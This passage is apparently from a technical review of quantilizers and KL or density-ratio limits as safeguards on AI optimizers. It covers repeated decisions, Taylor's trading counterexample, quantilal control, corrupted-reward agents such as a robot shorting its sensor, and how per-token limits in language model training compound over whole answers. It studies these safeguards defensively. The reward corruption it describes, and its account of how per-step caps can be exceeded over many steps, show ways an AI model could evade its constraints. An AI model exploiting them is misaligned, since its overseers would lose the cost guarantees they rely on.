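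The paper calls it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has such a silent teacher, and infers that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data. This inference holds only if the agent is nearly always silent. If it were silent in only half its conversations, the same reasoning would give about 4.3 nats, and the 10-nat teachers were silent only some of the time. The experiment shows that a policy can steer a predictive model towards a simple, unhelpful pattern on a small budget, but it does not test the theorem's claim that nearly optimal behaviour is simple.

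They propose solving this with a base that never overestimates the demonstrator's probabilities. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model assigns to it. If the true demonstrator is among those models, which holds with high probability for a suitable setting, then P(a) ≤ H(a) for every action. Any KL limit relative to P then also holds relative to H, as does a ratio cap, since Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q implies Q(a) ≤ H(a)/q. The imitator's action probabilities can sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks a human for help. The imitator is intractable to compute, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it.

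### An early test with learned quantilizers

Carey's experiments, published in 2019, were an early test of quantilizers trained on human play. Each of his three environments changes the reward in a standard simulated task.

| Environment | Recorded plays | Stated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | how far right the car is | minus one for each time step before it reaches the goal |
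| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | average forward lean | time upright plus distance covered |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | game score | game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers |

For each q, a neural network learned to imitate the recorded plays with the highest stated scores. The quantilizers achieved higher true scores than the reinforcement learners in all three environments, but Hopper was the only one where a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too broad. Quantilization did best in Hopper even though the theory gives a guarantee only for pinball.

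One likely reason is the amount of data. The top one percent of plays contains about 38 plays in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in pinball. As q fell, the quantilizers' stated scores rose in Hopper and Mountain Car but showed no clear trend in pinball, so the networks trained on pinball may not have been close to true quantilizers.

Carey did not measure density ratios, and the policy trained in Hopper almost certainly exceeded the cap on them. The human players could only push each joint fully one way, fully the other way, or not at all. The trained policy instead applied the average of the network's predictions, usually a force that no player could have used. Such actions have zero probability under the demonstrators, so the density ratio is infinite. The success in Hopper is evidence that imitating high-scoring plays can work, but it does not support the cost guarantee.

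## Applying the bounds to repeated decisions

A policy that respects its cap on every single decision can exceed it enormously over a series of decisions. Suppose the owner asks for a plan T times, and the assistant quantilizes separately each time. The probability of a whole series is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the density ratios multiply too:

w(a₁, …, a_T) = w(a₁) · … · w(a_T) ≤ q^(−T).

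If the base distribution depends on earlier plans, the same formula holds with each factor conditional on what came before. When harm can depend on the whole series of T choices, the expected cost is therefore at most q^(−T) times the expected cost under the base distribution. For 20 choices at q = 0.5, that factor is 2²⁰, or about a million.

A policy can reach this limit. Suppose managers close the shop on time half the weeks and keep it open late the other half, choosing at random each week, and staying open late always scores higher. A 0.5-quantilizer then stays open late every week. If the staff quit after 20 late weeks in a row, they have about a one-in-a-million chance of quitting within 20 weeks under the base, but are certain to quit under the quantilizer.

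The KL divergences of the separate decisions add up, so the total over T decisions is T log(1/q) for quantilizers without straddling plans. The max-divergence of the series is also T log(1/q), which is 13.9 nats in this example.

An owner who wants to limit the factor for a series of T decisions to F can set q = F^(−1/T) for each decision. For a factor of 100, q is 0.79 over 20 decisions and 0.995 over 1,000. In the second case, the assistant may discard only the worst half percent of plans each time.

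### Choosing jointly or separately

Taylor illustrated the problem in 2015 with two independent games. In each game, the agent chooses a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. Each pair of choices is a point in a square, with the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis.

Quantilizing each game separately at 12.5 percent selects the pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. These form a small square in the top right corner that covers 1/64 of the area. Quantilizing the pair jointly at 12.5 percent selects the pairs that sum to at least 1.5. These form a triangle in the same corner that covers 1/8 of the area and contains the small square. If all the harm falls in the small square, separate quantilization multiplies the base's expected cost by 64 and joint quantilization multiplies it by 8.

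Separate quantilization also earns more here, but only because it moves further from the base. At an equal cap, the joint version has the higher score:

| Policy | Expected total score | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.000 | 1 |
| Separate, q = 0.354 in each game | 1.646 | 8 |
| Joint, q = 0.125 | 1.667 | 8 |
| Separate, q = 0.125 in each game | 1.875 | 64 |
| Joint, q = 1/64 | 1.882 | 64 |

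The difference grows with the number of games. With 20 games and an overall factor of 100, the base scores 10, separate quantilization about 12.1 and joint quantilization about 13.4.

The joint quantilizer can still play one game at a time. It draws a first number x between 0.5 and 1 with density ratio 8(x − 0.5), then draws a second number uniformly between 1.5 − x and 1, which has density ratio 1/(x − 0.5). The product of the two ratios is always 8. For example, the ratios are 4 and 2 when the first number is 1, and 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.6.

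To choose its actions for all the games jointly, the agent has to know about the later games when it plays the first. Carey applies this joint approach to multi-step tasks by treating whole policies as the actions and the return over an episode as the utility.

### Costs that add up

Separate quantilization has a much better guarantee if the total cost is a sum of non-negative costs, one for each decision:

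c(a₁, …, a_T) = c′(a₁) + … + c′(a_T).

When the total cost c is the sum of the costs of T decisions, the simple bound applies to each term, and adding the terms gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c]/q for any T. If the shop adopts 20 plans and their harms add, the expected total harm is 38 thousand dollars under the base distribution. Under the 0.4-quantilizer it is 70 thousand, below the bound of 38/0.4 = 95 thousand.

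Taylor warned that assuming additive costs can be dangerous. In her counterexample, an AI system buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base does each with probability 1/2. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. A policy whose trades spell out the source code of a hostile AI would cause a catastrophe. No single trade is more than twice as likely under this policy as under the base, so an owner who assumes additive costs would conclude that the policy is at most twice as costly. But the density ratio of the whole series is 2^1,000,000.

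Taylor did not expect separate quantilization to produce that file. A 0.5-quantilizer would take the better-looking trade every minute, so the resulting file would record its market forecasts. But she argued that the additive assumption would also permit a policy that does produce that file.

She left open whether a weaker assumption could permit separate quantilization while excluding such cases. One candidate is to assume that the cost is a sum of non-negative terms, each of which depends on at most k decisions. If the decisions are independent, the factor is then q^(−k) for any number of decisions T. With q = 0.5 and k = 3, it is 8. But the owner would have to know that no harm depends on a combination of more than k decisions, which is hard to establish when nobody has specified the cost.

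### The KL bound over many decisions

Suppose the total cost under P has mean Tm and is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ√T, as it is when the T costs are independent and each has parameter σ. If each decision has the same KL divergence from the base, the total is T · KL, and the sub-Gaussian bound becomes

E_Q[c] ≤ Tm + σ√T · √(2T · KL) = T(m + σ√(2 KL)).

The bound for T decisions is T times the bound for a single decision. For the wear on the staff, with m = 10 and σ = 1, a 0.01-quantilizer's bound is about 13 per decision and 261 for 20 decisions.

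This bound depends on the condition on the total, just as the quantilizer's bound depends on additivity. If the costs rise and fall together under the base, the total's parameter can be as high as σT. The excess over the base's mean then grows as T^1.5 instead of T, and the bound for 20 decisions is 471.

A harm that depends on a pattern breaks the condition. A policy that always produces one particular series out of 2^T equally likely ones has a KL divergence of T log 2, so under the condition, that series can cost at most T(m + σ√(2 log 2)), or about T(m + 1.18σ). For 20 weeks of wear on the staff, this bound is 224. If the staff quit after 20 late weeks and replacing them costs 10,000, the condition is false. The owner would probably not discover this from experience, because the base produces 20 late weeks in only one series in a million. The trading example breaks the condition in the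 same way.

### Quantilal control

In most repeated decisions, one choice affects the situation the agent faces in the next. Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control extends the additive assumption to this case for finite Markov decision processes. These have finitely many states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

Each state s has a stated reward R(s) and an unknown, non-negative penalty h(s), so the true reward is R(s) − h(s). Rewards and penalties at later times count for less, with the same discounting for both. Let Z_Q(s) be the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s, and Z_P(s) the base's share. The owner knows only that the base's mean penalty is at most k. A quantilal policy has the highest guaranteed value under this assumption. The two-line proof of the quantilizer's bound carries over to shares of time, so the guaranteed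 value of a policy is

E_{Z_Q}[R] − k · max_s (Z_Q(s)/Z_P(s)).

These shares are a form of the occupancy measures that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their penalties. Because the ratio is between shares of time rather than probabilities of whole histories, it need not grow with the number of decisions.

Kosoy proves that some quantilal policy depends only on the current state and the time. With geometric discounting, where each step counts a fixed fraction less than the one before, some quantilal policy depends only on the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, such a policy may have to choose at random. If the base is also stationary, meaning it always chooses by the same rule, the best guaranteed value converges as the discounting becomes weaker.

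With geometric discounting, linear programming can find a quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, and let M be a cap on the ratio. The transition probabilities impose linear equations on the x(s, a), and the cap requires that the shares for each state sum to at most M · Z_P(s). The objective, the sum of x(s, a)R(s) minus kM, is also linear. In state s, the resulting policy takes each action a with probability proportional to x(s, a).

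The method covers a pattern of decisions only if the state records it. For the shop, 21 states are enough to count consecutive late weeks, from 0 to 20 or more. In the long run, the base spends about one millionth of its time in the last state, so a policy with M = 10 spends at most about ten millionths there. In the trading example, the state would have to record the whole file, which takes about 2^1,000,000 states. Even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would take too long to run.

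Quantilal control also assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the base policy, and always observes its current state. Kosoy left unknown transition probabilities, hidden states and continuous state spaces to later work.

### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that observe a false reward in some states. For example, a household robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. They assume that at most n of N states are corrupt, and that true and observed rewards lie between 0 and 1.

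In the simple case, the agent can reach every state and stay there. It explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays in it. This is a quantilizer whose base is uniform over states and whose q is the fraction of states that meet this threshold. The agent's chance of settling in a corrupt state is at most (n/N)/q, by the simple bound for events. The agent makes only one random choice, so this bound does not grow with time.

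They also assume that high rewards are common, so that q is at least 1 − δ. The long-run average true reward is then at least

δ(1 − (n/N)/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(n/N), which guarantees (1 − √(n/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the guaranteed value is 0.94.

An agent that cannot stay in one state must choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues explain why picking at random from the policies with high observed reward can fail. If there are many ways to enter and leave a single corrupt state, most of those policies may get their reward from it. The 1/q bound still holds, but the base distribution, which is uniform over policies, is already bad. They instead group the rewarding states into non-overlapping sets, each supporting a different policy, and pick each policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. They regard this version as purely theoretical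 because of the data and computation it needs. Its guarantee is also weak in environments where the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

One experiment tested quantilizers in a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. With four goal tiles, quantilizers averaged 0.67 to 0.77. With one goal tile, they averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All other tiles gave at most 0.1, so every threshold admitted only the goal tile and the corrupt tile, and a uniform choice between them would average about 0.45. The lower figures suggest that the agent did not choose uniformly.

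### Tokens and answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, but harm usually depends on the whole answer. For example, a recipe for poison is harmful even though its individual words are not. A limit per token therefore gives a very different guarantee from a limit per answer.

The density ratio of an answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each token may be 1 percent more likely than under the base, a 500-token answer may be about 145 times as likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training reasoning models, uses a much looser limit. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives GRPO's full objective, which stops increasing with a good token's probability once the token's ratio exceeds 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, 500 ratios at that limit multiply to about 4 × 10³⁹. This clipping does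 not strictly cap the ratios, which compare the model with the version that generated the training samples, not with the original base.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the corresponding sum for KL. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the total of its token divergences, averaged over the texts that the new policy writes. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) adds that the calculation must include the token that ends the text.

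Developers often spread the KL penalty over the tokens and give the reward at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This alone does not change the total penalty, but the way they compute the gradient can. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), a popular method adds up the gradients of the separate token divergences. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the gradient of the answer-level KL penalizes a token for the divergence of everything that follows it, whereas the token-level gradient counts only the divergence at the token itself. Training with the token-level gradient therefore does not discourage a token that leads to large departures later.

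Token-level training does not always make the ratio grow with length. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two training targets. One multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is its reward, and normalizes. The other does the same for each token with exp(A/β), where the advantage A is how much the token raises the expected reward. If the advantages are exact, they sum to R minus the mean reward and average zero at each step. By Jensen's inequality, normalizing then cannot raise the answer's ratio, so under both targets that ratio is at most exp((R − E[R])/β), regardless of the answer's length. But errors in estimated advantages can accumulate over the tokens, and repeated rounds of training multiply the ratios again.

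The bounds for best-of-n sampling also depend on whether the selection is made over blocks or whole answers. In the blockwise version that Beirami and colleagues analyse, a model generates n candidates for the next few tokens, keeps the best and continues from there. Each block can multiply the density ratio by up to n. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), the bound on KL with blocks of 16 tokens is 2.9 nats for two candidates per block and 27.7 for sixteen. These figures correspond to about 15 blocks per answer, so with sixteen candidates the density ratio can reach 16¹⁵, or about 10¹⁸. Picking the best of sixteen complete answers gives a KL of at most 1.84 nats and a density ratio of at most 16.

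Blockwise selection is attractive because it effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete answers, as Beirami and colleagues explain. But the cap on the density ratio grows just as fast. With six candidates in each of 15 blocks, the cap is 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion. Generating six complete answers and choosing among them takes about as much text, but the cap is 6.

A limit on the probability ratio of a whole answer still allows larger ratios for individual tokens. In Taylor's two games, the joint quantilizer's second choice could have a ratio above 8 after an unlikely first choice, and the same can happen with tokens in a text. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that models trained with DPO gave a small share of tokens very different probabilities from the reference model, even though DPO penalizes KL divergence over whole answers.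 The token that ends the answer lost the most probability. Making that token less likely tends to make answers longer, which raises the total ratio that a per-token limit allows.

Even a whole answer may be only one step in an AI agent's task. If a harm depends on 50 answers together, a cap of 2 on each answer allows the expected harm to grow by a factor of up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If the harms of separate answers add up and no answer affects the situation in which the agent writes the next, the total expected harm can grow by a factor of at most 2.
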